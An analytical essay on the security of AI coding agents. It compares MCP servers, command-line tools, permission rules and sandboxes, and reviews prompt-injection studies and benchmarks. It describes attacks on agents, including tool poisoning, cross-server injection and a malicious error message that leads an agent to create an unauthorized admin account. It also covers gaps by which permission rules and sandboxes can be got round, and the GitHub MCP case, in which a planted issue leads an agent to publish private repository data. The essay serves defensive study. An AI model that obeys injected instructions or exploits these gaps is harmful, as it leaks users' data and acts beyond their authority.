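Another reply is that connections give the agent access to data that is not on the machine, such as customer records, company email or the chats in the WhatsApp demonstration.

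Logins stored on a developer's machine often let the agent's shell reach remote data too, so how much access a connection adds depends on where the developer has already logged in. If command-line tools on a laptop can read the company's cloud storage, connecting the agent to that storage through MCP may give it little more than a second way to read the same data. But connecting the agent to the customer database exposes records that the shell could not have reached if the laptop holds no login for it.

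## The case that permissions and isolation matter more than the connection

A third view is that exposure depends less on the number of connections than on whose credentials the agent uses, what those credentials allow and where the agent's processes run. On this view, an agent with several tightly limited servers can be safer than one with no servers and an unrestricted shell, and moving a task from the shell to a narrow connection can reduce exposure.

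Ben Lorica, editor of the Gradient Flow newsletter, recommends in *What happens when your agent can touch money* that developers choose between a shell and MCP by asking how much authority the agent receives and whom it is acting for. He warns that without a sandbox, separate credentials and approval steps, it is very hard to stop an agent with a raw shell from making unauthorized changes. This argument is mostly about the harm term in the risk formula. Some injection will eventually succeed, so the developer should limit what a misled agent can do.

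### MCP versus the command line

In early 2026, developers argued publicly over whether agents needed MCP when they could run ordinary command-line programs. Much of the argument was about the space that tool descriptions take up in the model's context. The security part was about who holds the credentials.

Supporters of the command line often treat inherited credentials, the logins already on the developer's machine, as an advantage. In *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, Haldar describes being signed in to the GitHub, Google Cloud and Cloudflare command-line programs on a personal machine, so that agents can use them. An attacker who persuades the agent to run a command can use those logins too.

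*MCP vs CLI Tools*, published in April 2026, makes the opposite case. Scott Buchanan, who wrote it, is marketing chief of Stacklok, which sells an MCP platform. He compares two ways for an agent to look up a customer in a database. With a command-line program, the database password is in a file or setting on the agent's machine. With MCP, the agent sends a customer number to a server, which holds the password, checks the request and runs it under an account with few rights. The server can also record which user's agent made the call, and an administrator can withdraw one user's access without affecting anyone else's.

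Buchanan concedes that the command line suits a developer working alone and is easier to inspect. A person can read a shell command in full and run it again, whereas an MCP call doesn't show what the server does with its inputs. But Buchanan overstates what MCP guarantees by describing authorization as mandatory for remote servers when it is optional. A local server also doesn't usually keep credentials off the laptop.

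chrlschn.dev's *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026) separates the local and remote cases. Its author, Charles Chen, works at the software company Motion and had turned down vendors' MCP products there. Chen sees little reason to run a local server instead of a simple command-line program. A remote server shared by a whole company is different, because developers sign in to it as themselves and never receive the keys to the services behind it. When an engineer leaves, the company revokes one token. Chen adds that none of this matters much to individuals.

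In *Missing from the MCP debate*, Traub describes a contractor whose company account has been disabled but whose laptop still has three agents with working keys. Traub, who works for Amazon Web Services, proposes remote MCP servers tied to the company's single sign-on system. A commenter from Apideck, which makes a credential vault, replied that a command-line program with short-lived, revocable tokens would stop working just as quickly. Traub agreed that what matters is where an organization manages its credentials, and that remote MCP servers are just one of the options.

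After that exchange, the dispute is much less about the protocol. Scoped tokens and quick revocation are good security practice for either route. Audit records don't depend on MCP either. Codex users can export logs of approval decisions and tool results, though this is off by default. OpenAI's security staff use such logs to reconstruct what an agent was asked to do and what it did. A company's MCP server can record only the calls that pass through it, so it misses whatever the agent does from the shell.

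Several participants in this debate have commercial interests in it. Stacklok sells MCP infrastructure, AWS sells the cloud services on which companies run such servers, and Apideck sells an alternative. Lorica has a role at the Linux Foundation, which hosts the fund that oversees MCP. Their descriptions of how credentials move are easy to check, but none of them measured whether one arrangement leads to fewer successful attacks.

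### The same issue by two routes

In one setup for the earlier task of building the feature in issue 212, the developer has logged in to the tracker's command-line program, and the agent runs it from the shell. The program acts as the developer, so it can read every project the developer can and may also post comments or close issues. The agent's commands can reach the tracker login and any other keys stored on the laptop, such as those for a cloud account.

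In the other setup, the company runs a remote MCP server, which holds a token that can only read issues in this one project. The laptop has no tracker login but still needs a credential for the server. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex can keep such credentials in a file or in the operating system's password store, or read a token from an environment variable, a setting available to programs on the machine. An attacker who steals that credential can call the server but gets only the access the server allows.

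A malicious comment on issue 212 reaches the model in both setups. What the agent can do next depends heavily on the shell:

| Setup | Access to the tracker | Other logins on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line program with the developer's login | Everything the developer can read or change | Usable from the shell |
| Remote server, no shell | Reading one project's issues | Not usable by commands, though file tools may be able to read them |
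| Remote server, shell on, old tracker login kept | Everything the developer can read or change | Usable from the shell |
| Remote server, shell on, old tracker login removed | Reading one project's issues | Usable from the shell |
| Remote server, shell in a sandbox that blocks stored logins | Reading one project's issues | Out of reach of shell commands |

As the third row shows, the read-only token doesn't help while the old login remains. Removing the login limits access to the tracker but not to the cloud keys. A misled agent could still use those keys from the shell, and could send out the company's code if the shell has network access.

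Turning off the shell would solve this, but the agent also needs it to run tests. The practical version of the safer setup is in the last row, where the developer keeps the shell but limits what its commands can read and contact. Safety also depends on where the limit is enforced. If the token is read-only, the tracker rejects posts from any program. If the token can write and the developer has only configured the agent's program to block the posting tool, a shell command that obtains the token may still be able to post.

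### What rules and sandboxes cover

Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce an agent's permission system to two questions: what it can touch and when it must ask. Sandboxes mainly determine the first, and approval rules mainly determine the second. Both treat built-in commands and MCP tools somewhat differently.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks a developer's deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. The program enforces these rules, so a misled model can't override them.

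For shell commands, the rules match the text of the command. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program, because the agent can run the same program with a command the rule doesn't match. For example, a rule against pushing code to a remote repository blocks the usual form of the command but misses others. Similarly, rules that forbid reading a file cover the built-in file tools and common commands for viewing files, but not a script that opens the file itself.

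For MCP tools, the rules match the names of the server and the tool. A developer can allow every tool on one server whose name begins with "get", or deny all MCP tools at once. This is simpler than matching command text, since a tool has one name and the agent can't rephrase it. But a developer can't be certain from the name what a third-party server does when the agent calls the tool. Rules in a settings file also can't restrict an MCP tool by its inputs. They can let the agent read issues but can't limit it to one project's issues, so the server or its token has to do that.

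Codex offers similar controls. A user can choose which of a server's tools are available and set the approval mode for the whole server or for individual tools, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*. Codex always requires approval for tools that a server labels as destructive, but this protection depends on the server labeling its tools accurately.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access. The sandbox's limits on network addresses also don't apply to the built-in tool for fetching web pages. OpenAI and Cursor likewise describe their sandboxes as limits on the commands an agent runs, and in the WhatsApp demonstration Cursor's check on the MCP call was a confirmation box. A sandbox on a laptop can't contain a remote server, because the server's code runs on another machine.

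According to guidance from the University of Vermont, an agent can reach files through built-in tools or through the shell, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

A sandbox also doesn't necessarily protect credentials. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can still read most of the computer, including files that hold keys. Anthropic supplies no standard list of credentials to block, so the developer has to name them. The developer can also mask a credential. On Linux, a command then receives a placeholder instead of, say, a GitHub token, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real token into requests to approved addresses. On macOS, Claude Code blocks access to a masked file.

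Masking gives a command-line program one of the benefits that Buchanan claims for MCP, because the agent can use a key without seeing it. An attacker then can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. But a misled agent can still do anything the key allows at the approved addresses, just as it can with a key held by an MCP server, so a hidden key still needs narrow permissions.

For broader coverage, a developer can run all of Claude Code inside a virtual machine or a container, which is a closed-off environment with its own files and network rules. Local MCP servers then run inside the same boundary. Anthropic's cloud sessions work this way and keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine, giving the agent a scoped credential instead. Anthropic warns that any setup with outbound network access can still leak data the agent can read.

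### Agents that write programs to call their tools

Some newer MCP clients make the shell and MCP harder to tell apart. Anthropic and Cloudflare have both introduced a design in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools, instead of calling them one at a time. The program runs in a separate environment, and only its final result goes back to the model.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with the usual one using three OpenAI models and ten MCP servers, on tasks that needed one to three servers. The code-writing design used fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, and took less time on average. It finished most tasks in a single turn, while the usual design often needed dozens. The quality of the results was similar except on some three-server tasks, where the program sometimes missed a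 condition that the step-by-step agent could recover from by retrying.

The researchers also identified 16 classes of attack on the code-writing design. Some begin before any code runs, with misleading file names or tool descriptions. In others, text returned by a tool becomes part of a command, or an error message influences how the model rewrites a failed program. The rest involve what malicious code could do once it runs, such as sending data out or trying to escape its isolation.

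The researchers demonstrated four attacks using a database server that the attacker partly controlled. Two worked against both designs. One reversed the meaning of a search, and the other trapped the agent in an endless loop. They report the remaining two only for the code-writing design. In one, a false result made the agent return another person's records. In the other, a malicious error message led it to create an unauthorized administrator account.

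The agent's program already had permission to add users, so it could create that account without escaping the sandbox. Felendler and colleagues conclude that sandboxing alone is not enough. A credential that couldn't create accounts would have stopped the attack in either design, which supports the case for narrow permissions. The usual design also lets a person step in between calls, and a single program that makes many calls offers fewer chances to do so.

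However, the evidence that the code-writing design is more dangerous is thin. The security tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind current models, and the paper gives no success rates for the individual attacks. The last attack may not be specific to the newer design, since an ordinary MCP agent also reads error messages and could follow an instruction in one. The researchers' defences blocked all four attacks but were not tested against an attacker who knew about them.

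### Broad scopes and shells that stay on

The case for narrow connections depends on people making them narrow. TrueFoundry, a company that sells infrastructure for running AI systems, warns that Claude Code by default inherits everything its connected servers can do, and that an agent with a database tool can often read far more than its task requires. The company offers no data, but the concern is reasonable. Broad access saves the developer from repeated failures and requests for more permission, and some services may not offer a token limited to what the task needs.

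A shared remote server can also concentrate risk, because a flaw in a server that holds keys for the whole company could expose many people's data at once, whereas a stolen laptop exposes one developer's keys. Chen's arrangement makes access easier to revoke and record, but the company has to protect the server against that larger loss.

The more basic problem is that developers usually add tools without taking the shell away. Buchanan says the most common arrangement in production combines command-line programs for local work with MCP for remote services. For a coding agent, that usually means the third or fourth row of the table, where the agent can still use the other logins on the laptop, however well designed the MCP server is. Even a narrow token adds to what the agent can read if it had no access to the tracker before.

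Permissions on single tools can also miss dangerous combinations. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) point out in *ToolGuardian* that network access may be fine for checking the weather but unsafe after the agent has read sensitive data. They tested rules that take the task and earlier actions into account, and the full set gave the correct result in all 20 scenarios. Performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's behaviour matched its stated purpose. The test was small and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so it shows that such rules can work but not how well they would work in daily use.

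Permission rules and sandboxes also fail. More than half of the 29 flaws in NCC Group's white paper were ways to bypass permission checks or escape sandboxes. Even when rules and sandboxes work, they do more to limit what a misled agent can do than to limit who can mislead it. An agent with a read-only token for the issue tracker still reads strangers' comments and can still edit the company's code.

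## Experiments on whether connected agents are easier to mislead

Permissions and sandboxes limit what a misled agent can do, but how often attackers mislead it is a separate question. To test whether external tools make a difference, a researcher could run the same agent on the same tasks against the same attacks, with and without those tools. Several groups published injection tests in 2026, but most compared models, products or defences. The closest to a controlled test of external tools compared MCP with direct function calls.

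### The same tools through MCP and through direct calls

In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios against agents that reached their tools through either MCP or direct function calls. They adapted 312 scenarios from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two public collections of injection tests, and wrote the other 137 to exercise features specific to MCP. Four of their five MCP servers handled files, Git repositories, a database and Slack messages, and they built the fifth to act as an attacker. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

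The researchers kept the tools' behaviour, the malicious text and the way they prompted the models the same in both arms. They also slowed the direct calls to match MCP's delays. These are the attack success rates they report:

| Attack type | Direct calls | MCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 points |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 points |
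| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 points |
| Server's own requests to the model | No equivalent | 67.2% | None |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 points |

On these figures, moving the same tools to MCP doubles the attacker's success rate.

Maloyan and Namiot blame three weaknesses in MCP's design. Servers declare their own capabilities and nobody verifies them. A server can send the model text as though the user had written it. Results from all the servers enter one context, with no record of which server supplied what. They attribute the largest gap, in attacks that spread between servers, to this last weakness.

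That explanation is incomplete. A program that calls its tools directly usually puts all their results into one context too, unless its developer has built in separation, so it isn't clear why the direct calls did so much better. The gap for indirect injection is also puzzling, because the same malicious text reached the same models from equivalent tools, and none of the three weaknesses obviously makes that text more persuasive. The way the test program presented each result to the model may have mattered. If so, part of the difference comes from that program, not from MCP.

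The fourth row of the table covers sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the application's model to generate text. Three applications that the researchers examined, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, did not show users that such requests came from a server. Attack success rates ranged from 58.3 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1 per cent with Llama. MCP makes this attack possible, and there is no baseline for comparison because direct function calls have no such feature. The July 2026 revision of MCP reduces the opportunity for this attack by restricting when a server may send such requests.

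### Problems with the totals

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 23–41 per cent, which doesn't match the table. The differences in the table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, or from 53 to 211 per cent as relative increases. The abstract's range looks like the two larger differences with the decimals cut off, which would leave out indirect injection, the attack that matters most in this debate.

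The overall figures are also hard to reproduce. The total for direct calls, 26.4 per cent, is the simple average of its three rows. The table gives 52.8 per cent for MCP, but the simple average of its four rows is 57.1 per cent, or 53.7 per cent without sampling. Different numbers of scenarios in each row can't explain both totals if the two arms contained the same mix of the three shared attack types. In that case, a total of 26.4 per cent for direct calls would imply at least 53.4 per cent for MCP, and including sampling would raise it further. The discrepancy is too small to change the direction of the result, but the individual rows are safer to use than the totals.

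Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), repeats most of the table. It reports 847 scenarios, the same three models and identical rates for the three shared attack types. It omits the sampling row and gives the MCP average as 53.7 per cent, which does match its rows. It also corrects the presentation by describing the increase as 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The thesis, which Namiot advised, isn't an independent replication. Maloyan cautions that the rates apply only to the agents, scenarios and MCP configurations tested.

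### What the protocol test leaves open

Both arms of the experiment had the same tools. Agents reached Slack through direct calls in one arm and through MCP in the other, so the result measures the effect of the protocol. It can't show what happens when a developer connects Slack to an agent that had no access to it.

The experiment's setup also differs somewhat from current coding agents. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers analysed a December 2024 version of the specification. The agents could handle files and repositories, but the listed servers don't include a shell, the built-in tool that exposes a coding agent most.

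In another part of the study, which comes closer to measuring the effect of connecting, Maloyan and Namiot varied the number of servers while keeping one under the attacker's control. Attacks succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time with one server, 58.4 per cent with two, 67.1 per cent with three and 78.3 per cent with five. With five servers, the attacker also compromised the operation of other servers in 72.4 per cent of cases. This is evidence that each further connection can make a hostile server more dangerous, because the attacker has more tools to misuse. But every configuration included a malicious server, and the results can't be extrapolated to an agent with no servers, because it faces different attacks.

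The researchers also tested ways of separating servers. When they blocked all data transfer between servers, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3 to 8.7 per cent, but the agents completed only 61.8 per cent of their tasks, down from 94.2 per cent. When the user was asked to approve each transfer, 31.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 87.4 per cent of their tasks. A standing instruction not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the attack success rate only to 47.2 per cent.

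These results suggest that much of the cross-server risk depends on what the application allows, and a developer could enforce some of the same limits without changing MCP. The approval figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers assumed that users read each request carefully. They say their proposed extension to MCP cuts overall attack success to 12.4 per cent. The extension asks the user to approve transfers by default, so it is unclear why the reported success rate for cross-server attacks is 8.7 per cent, the figure for blocking transfers altogether.

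### Tool use and coding in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a much larger test of newer models. The security company Gray Swan ran the test as a three-week competition, with support from AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

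Each scenario began with a partly completed conversation between a user and an agent. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or the description of a proposed change. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Attacks sometimes succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

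Attacks succeeded 4.82 per cent of the time in tool-use scenarios and 2.51 per cent in coding scenarios. In a third group, where the agent operated a graphical interface through screenshots and mouse clicks, the rate was 3.13 per cent. The first two figures are not a direct comparison of connected and standalone agents, so they do not show that connecting an agent nearly doubles the danger.

The competition can't support that conclusion. The 18 tool-use scenarios included shopping, healthcare, finance and home automation, while the 15 coding scenarios involved software repositories and reviews of proposed changes. The tasks, the harmful actions and the places where attackers could write all differed between the two groups. The categories also don't separate connected agents from unconnected ones. Some of the tool-use scenarios covered developers' work, and a coding agent reviewing a stranger's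 proposed change reads outside text even if no one has added a server.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest another reason for the lower coding rate. They built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, but a language model simulated many of the tool results in the other scenarios. The coding conversations may therefore have looked more like the material that AI companies use in safety training. If so, making the tool-use scenarios more realistic might shrink the gap even if the agents' access stayed the same.

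Participants also chose which scenarios to attack and how much effort to put into each. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. One participant wrote 63 almost identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If participants like this one had spent more time on the coding scenarios, the ranking might have been different.

For the same reason, the published margins of error are too narrow for this purpose. The 95 per cent intervals are 4.68 to 4.96 per cent for tool use and 2.41 to 2.62 per cent for coding. They are narrow because the number of attempts was very large, but they don't account for the small number of scenarios or for the way one person's discovery can produce many successes.

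What counts as an attempt affects the comparison. Participants could try an attack privately and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The reported rates are based on all attempts, submitted or not. Across the competition, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 per cent of submissions. A scenario where people experimented more before submitting would have a lower rate even if its agent were no harder to mislead.

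The competition is more informative about differences between models. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 2.5 per cent of them and Qwen3 VL 235B followed 53 per cent. Uneven effort by attackers matters less in this test because the models faced largely the same attacks, although most of those attacks came from contests against weaker models. The difference between models in this test was far larger than the difference between tool use and coding in the competition.

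The absolute rates shouldn't be applied to daily use either. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off any additional filters around their models.

### Newer models and different settings

Anthropic publishes injection results in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and safety. The card for Claude Opus 5 gives separate rates for coding, for operating a graphical interface and for using a web browser. The following are the percentages of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on and no additional safeguards:

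| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Which settings are most vulnerable varies by model. Browser attacks worked far more often than coding attacks against Mythos 5, but the difference was small against Sonnet 5, which was most vulnerable when using a graphical interface. Giving an agent web access therefore does not add a fixed amount of risk.

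The attackers also differed. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, which had learned from earlier models on the same 40 scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. For the graphical interface, Shade trained directly on the 14 test scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each, and Anthropic chose the environments so that the model always saw the malicious text. A higher attack success rate in the browser test could therefore be due to a weaker agent or to better attacks.

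None of the three tests adds or removes an agent's connections, but they show how quickly an attack's chance of success can change for other reasons. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of attacks in the coding test fell by a factor of about twelve. Screening tool results for injected instructions reduced it further, from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent. In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines this screening with the classifier that blocks risky actions.

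Anthropic ran these tests on its own products, and it has since released models newer than Opus 5, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The Opus 5 rates are still much more recent than those in the MCP experiment, and they are a reason not to assume that a difference measured on 2024 models is still the same size.

### Why repeated attempts don't add up simply

The Opus 5 card also covers repeated attempts by the same attacker, which matter for connected agents because a mailbox or issue tracker can deliver one malicious message after another.

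Anthropic used a benchmark that grew out of the Gray Swan competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Against Opus 5, an attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance of at least one success within 15. If each attempt were independent, like a separate roll of the same dice, the second figure would follow from the first:

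chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − chance of success in one attempt)ⁿ

For Opus 5, this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0 per cent, which is half as high again as the reported figure. Rounding doesn't explain the difference. A rate that rounds to 0.2 per cent could lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 per cent, which would give between 2.2 and 3.7 per cent after 15 independent attempts. Other models on the same benchmark show the same effect, and it is largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

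| Model | One attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The likely reason is that successes cluster. Some situations are open to attack and others hardly at all, so a failed attempt suggests that the next will probably fail too. Suppose that 3.3 per cent of situations are vulnerable, that each attempt in them works 6 per cent of the time, and that attacks elsewhere never work. The average chance of success is then 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, as reported. These proportions are only an illustration, but under them an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 3.3 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 18 per cent if the attempts were independent.

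Successful attacks were clearly clustered in the graphical-interface test. Shade made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and 15 (0.54 per cent) succeeded. All 15 were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5 per cent. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. In the coding test, attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, compared with about 27 expected if attempts were independent. Shade's successes may also cluster because it adapts as it goes and can reuse an approach that has worked.

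A connection can therefore add to the danger in two ways that a single success rate doesn't distinguish. It can expose the agent to more attacks of a kind it already resists, which changes little, or it can put the agent in a new situation where it is vulnerable. An attacker who finds such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. For a given average success rate, clustering doesn't reduce the average number of successful attacks but concentrates them in fewer places, so most developers would see none and a few would see several.

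### Tests in which every agent has a connection

Some benchmarks focus on attacks that involve MCP. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor. Each applicable attack was run 15 times on each platform, first with no added defence and then, for some attacks, with each of two protection systems. Every test used MCP, so the study has no unconnected agents for comparison.

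Without added defences, the seven types of attack that the researchers class as server-side succeeded in an average of 75 to 78 per cent of runs, depending on the platform. Two attacks on client-server communication succeeded every time on all three platforms, in a controlled environment where the researchers had set up the conditions the attacks need. This result shows that the platforms had no protection once an attacker was in position, but not how easily an attacker could get there.

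Tool poisoning also succeeded in all 15 runs on every platform, while indirect injection succeeded in no more than five of 15 on any of them. Most of the indirect-injection runs failed for technical reasons, which Yang and colleagues count separately from refusals. Of the 45 runs, nine succeeded, the agents refused two, and 34 failed technically, including all 15 of OpenAI's. The results therefore show very little about whether these agents resist malicious tool results, and they offer only weak support for Invariant Labs' suggestion that models give more weight to tool descriptions than to tool results.

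The sample is also small. Claude Desktop refused direct prompt injection in all 15 runs, which is encouraging, but an attack that worked 18 per cent of the time would still fail every run in about one in 20 such tests. Repeating one attack shows how reliably that version works, but not how an agent would respond to the many versions an attacker could write.

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared seven applications that can connect to MCP servers, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. They focused on tool poisoning and found large differences. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while Cursor was highly susceptible to poisoning across tools and to instructions hidden in a tool's inputs. In a separate review of published reports, they rated the risk as low to medium for Claude Desktop and Claude Code, medium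 to high for Cursor, and high for Cline, another coding assistant.

Their research questions cover differences between applications, but not how the same application behaves without a server. They also rated Claude Desktop favourably, whereas in MCPSecBench tool poisoning succeeded against it in every run. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different attacks and the products change often, but developers can't rely on either as a lasting measure of a product's security.

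### Removing the files around a malicious skill

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks through skills, comes closer to changing one thing at a time. The researchers built 155 attacks into 47 ordinary tasks by altering the skills and the materials around them, such as helper scripts, stored memories and reference documents. The user's request was always harmless, and a program checked the files and records from each run for evidence of the unsafe action.

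Attack success rates ranged from 15.5 per cent for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to 50.3 per cent for Codex with GLM-5.1. The program running the model mattered as well as the model. GLM-5.1 followed only 33.5 per cent of the attacks in Claude Code, though MiniMax-M2.7 did about equally badly in both programs.

Using Codex with GPT-5.4, the researchers then removed the supporting files that contributed to the attack from 60 of the cases, but kept the altered skill text. With the files present, attacks succeeded in an average of 26.3 cases over three runs (25, 25 and 29). Without them, attacks succeeded in 15 cases in a single run. The drop is larger than the variation between the first three runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

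Almost all of the drop came from 20 cases in which the researchers had judged that the attack depended on something written instructions couldn't replace, such as a running program or a stored memory. Successes in those cases fell from an average of 11.3 to one. In the 25 cases where a file mainly carried the malicious content, the average fell only from 7.3 to six. In the other 15, where files made the attack look more credible, the result hardly changed. The large drop is partly built into the test, because an attack that needs a particular file can't work without it. The more useful finding is that the skill text was often enough when the other files only carried or supported the message.

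This test has no unconnected arm either, and it didn't measure unsafe behaviour without the malicious skill. Jin and colleagues did run the original tasks with clean skills, and Codex completed 50.0 per cent of them, compared with 31.7 per cent under attack. That comparison measures how much the attacks disrupted the work, but the clean runs have no attack success rate. Removing a file also doesn't disconnect an agent from an external service. The results are better evidence that material on the developer's own machine can mislead an agent without any MCP server.

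### Which effect the experiments measure

These experiments directly test only one of the three comparisons, the effect of the protocol. That test suggests that MCP is more dangerous, but it comes from one pair of researchers, used models from 2024, and found a cross-server gap whose size is hard to explain. None of the experiments measures the effect of connecting, because none runs an agent with only its built-in tools and then adds external ones. None measures the effect of substitution either, because none compares MCP with a command-line program.

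Some attacks can be studied without testing an unconnected agent for comparison. A malicious MCP server can't poison the tools of an agent that never connects to it, so the attack's success rate against that agent is zero, and every success against a connected agent is added risk. Other attacks, such as an instruction hidden in a repository, could reach both agents. Extra tools might distract the model and make it easier to mislead with these attacks, or they might make no difference. These experiments don't show which is true, and neither does the number of successful server attacks.

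Success rates from separate tests of standalone and connected agents can't replace a direct comparison. In the 2025 experiment on rule files, Liu and colleagues found that 67 to 84 per cent of attacks succeeded against Cursor with its automatic choice of model. Maloyan and Namiot's overall rate for agents using MCP was 52.8 per cent. The lower rate isn't evidence that connecting an agent makes it safer, because the two experiments used different attacks, agents, models and definitions of success.

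## What each setup can read, change and send out

The harm an injection attack can do depends largely on what the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send data. If a developer connects a customer database to the agent, a successful attack can do more harm, even if attacks are no more likely to succeed than before.

### What is already within reach

A coding agent needs a shell to run tests, but the shell also gives it access to other things in its environment. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent whose environment also holds API keys, a connection to internal services and write access to a shared file system. Goel calls this ambient authority, meaning access an agent has because of where it runs, whether or not the task needs it. Goel's agent runs in a cloud container. A developer's laptop may hold more credentials, because logins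 accumulate over years of work.

The Shai-Hulud 2 attack, which collected credentials from compromised machines, gives some idea of how many secrets a machine can hold. Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026*, a summary of research by the security company GitGuardian, counts 294,842 occurrences of secrets on 6,943 machines, or about 42 each. This average is a poor guide to any one laptop, because one key can occur several times on a machine and 59 per cent of the machines were CI/CD runners, which build and test software automatically. A later attack through the software package LiteLLM stole material including SSH keys, cloud credentials and API tokens from developers' machines, according to The Hacker News (2026).

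To find out what a connection adds, a developer has to subtract this existing access:

net addition = what the agent can read or do through the connection − what it could already read or do without it

Each item in the subtraction pairs a piece of data with an action. If a login on the laptop can already read a database, a server for that database adds access only if the server can do more, such as change the records.

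| Resource | Standalone agent with an unrestricted shell | What a connection may add | No net addition if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The current project and other copies on the disk | Private repositories the developer never downloaded | The laptop has a login for the code host |
| Tickets | Usually none | Issues, comments and customers' reports | The laptop has a login for the tracker |
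| Databases | Local test data | Production records | A file on the laptop holds the database password |
| Messages | Usually none | Email and chats, and sending in the user's name | A script on the laptop holds a working token |
| Production logs | Logs from local test runs | Logs from live systems, which may include customer details | A cloud login on the laptop can read them |
| Secrets | Keys in files and environment variables | The credential for a local server | The developer reused a key already on the laptop |
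| Ways to send data out | Any address the network allows | Comments, proposed code changes, emails and messages | The shell already has open network access |

A server for production logs may therefore add little access for an administrator whose laptop already has full cloud access, but a great deal for a colleague without it. Integrations are probably most likely to add access to messages, since fewer developers keep a command-line login for their email or chat.

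The table simplifies how agents can send data out. A company may block unknown addresses but allow traffic to its code host and chat service. An agent under these rules can't send data to an attacker's website, but it may be able to post the same data in a public comment on the code host.

An agent can also trigger actions that its own permissions don't allow. Goel gives the example of a sandboxed agent that can start a pipeline, an automated job that tests or deploys software. The job may run with production credentials that the agent never holds. Connecting a server that can start pipelines therefore lets a misled agent use those credentials indirectly. A standalone agent may be able to do the same if it can push code to a repository where each change starts a pipeline.

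### The GitHub server case

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) describes a well-known example of excessive access. Researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, then connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. The connection gave Claude Desktop access to both the public and the private repositories.

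Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public repository. The researchers, playing the attacker, opened one that contained instructions for the agent. Then, as the user, they asked the agent to look at the project's open issues, an ordinary request. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it on the public repository in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The information included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

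The server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and every call used permissions that the user had granted. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but the researchers suspected that many users choose to always allow them, as DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also reported.

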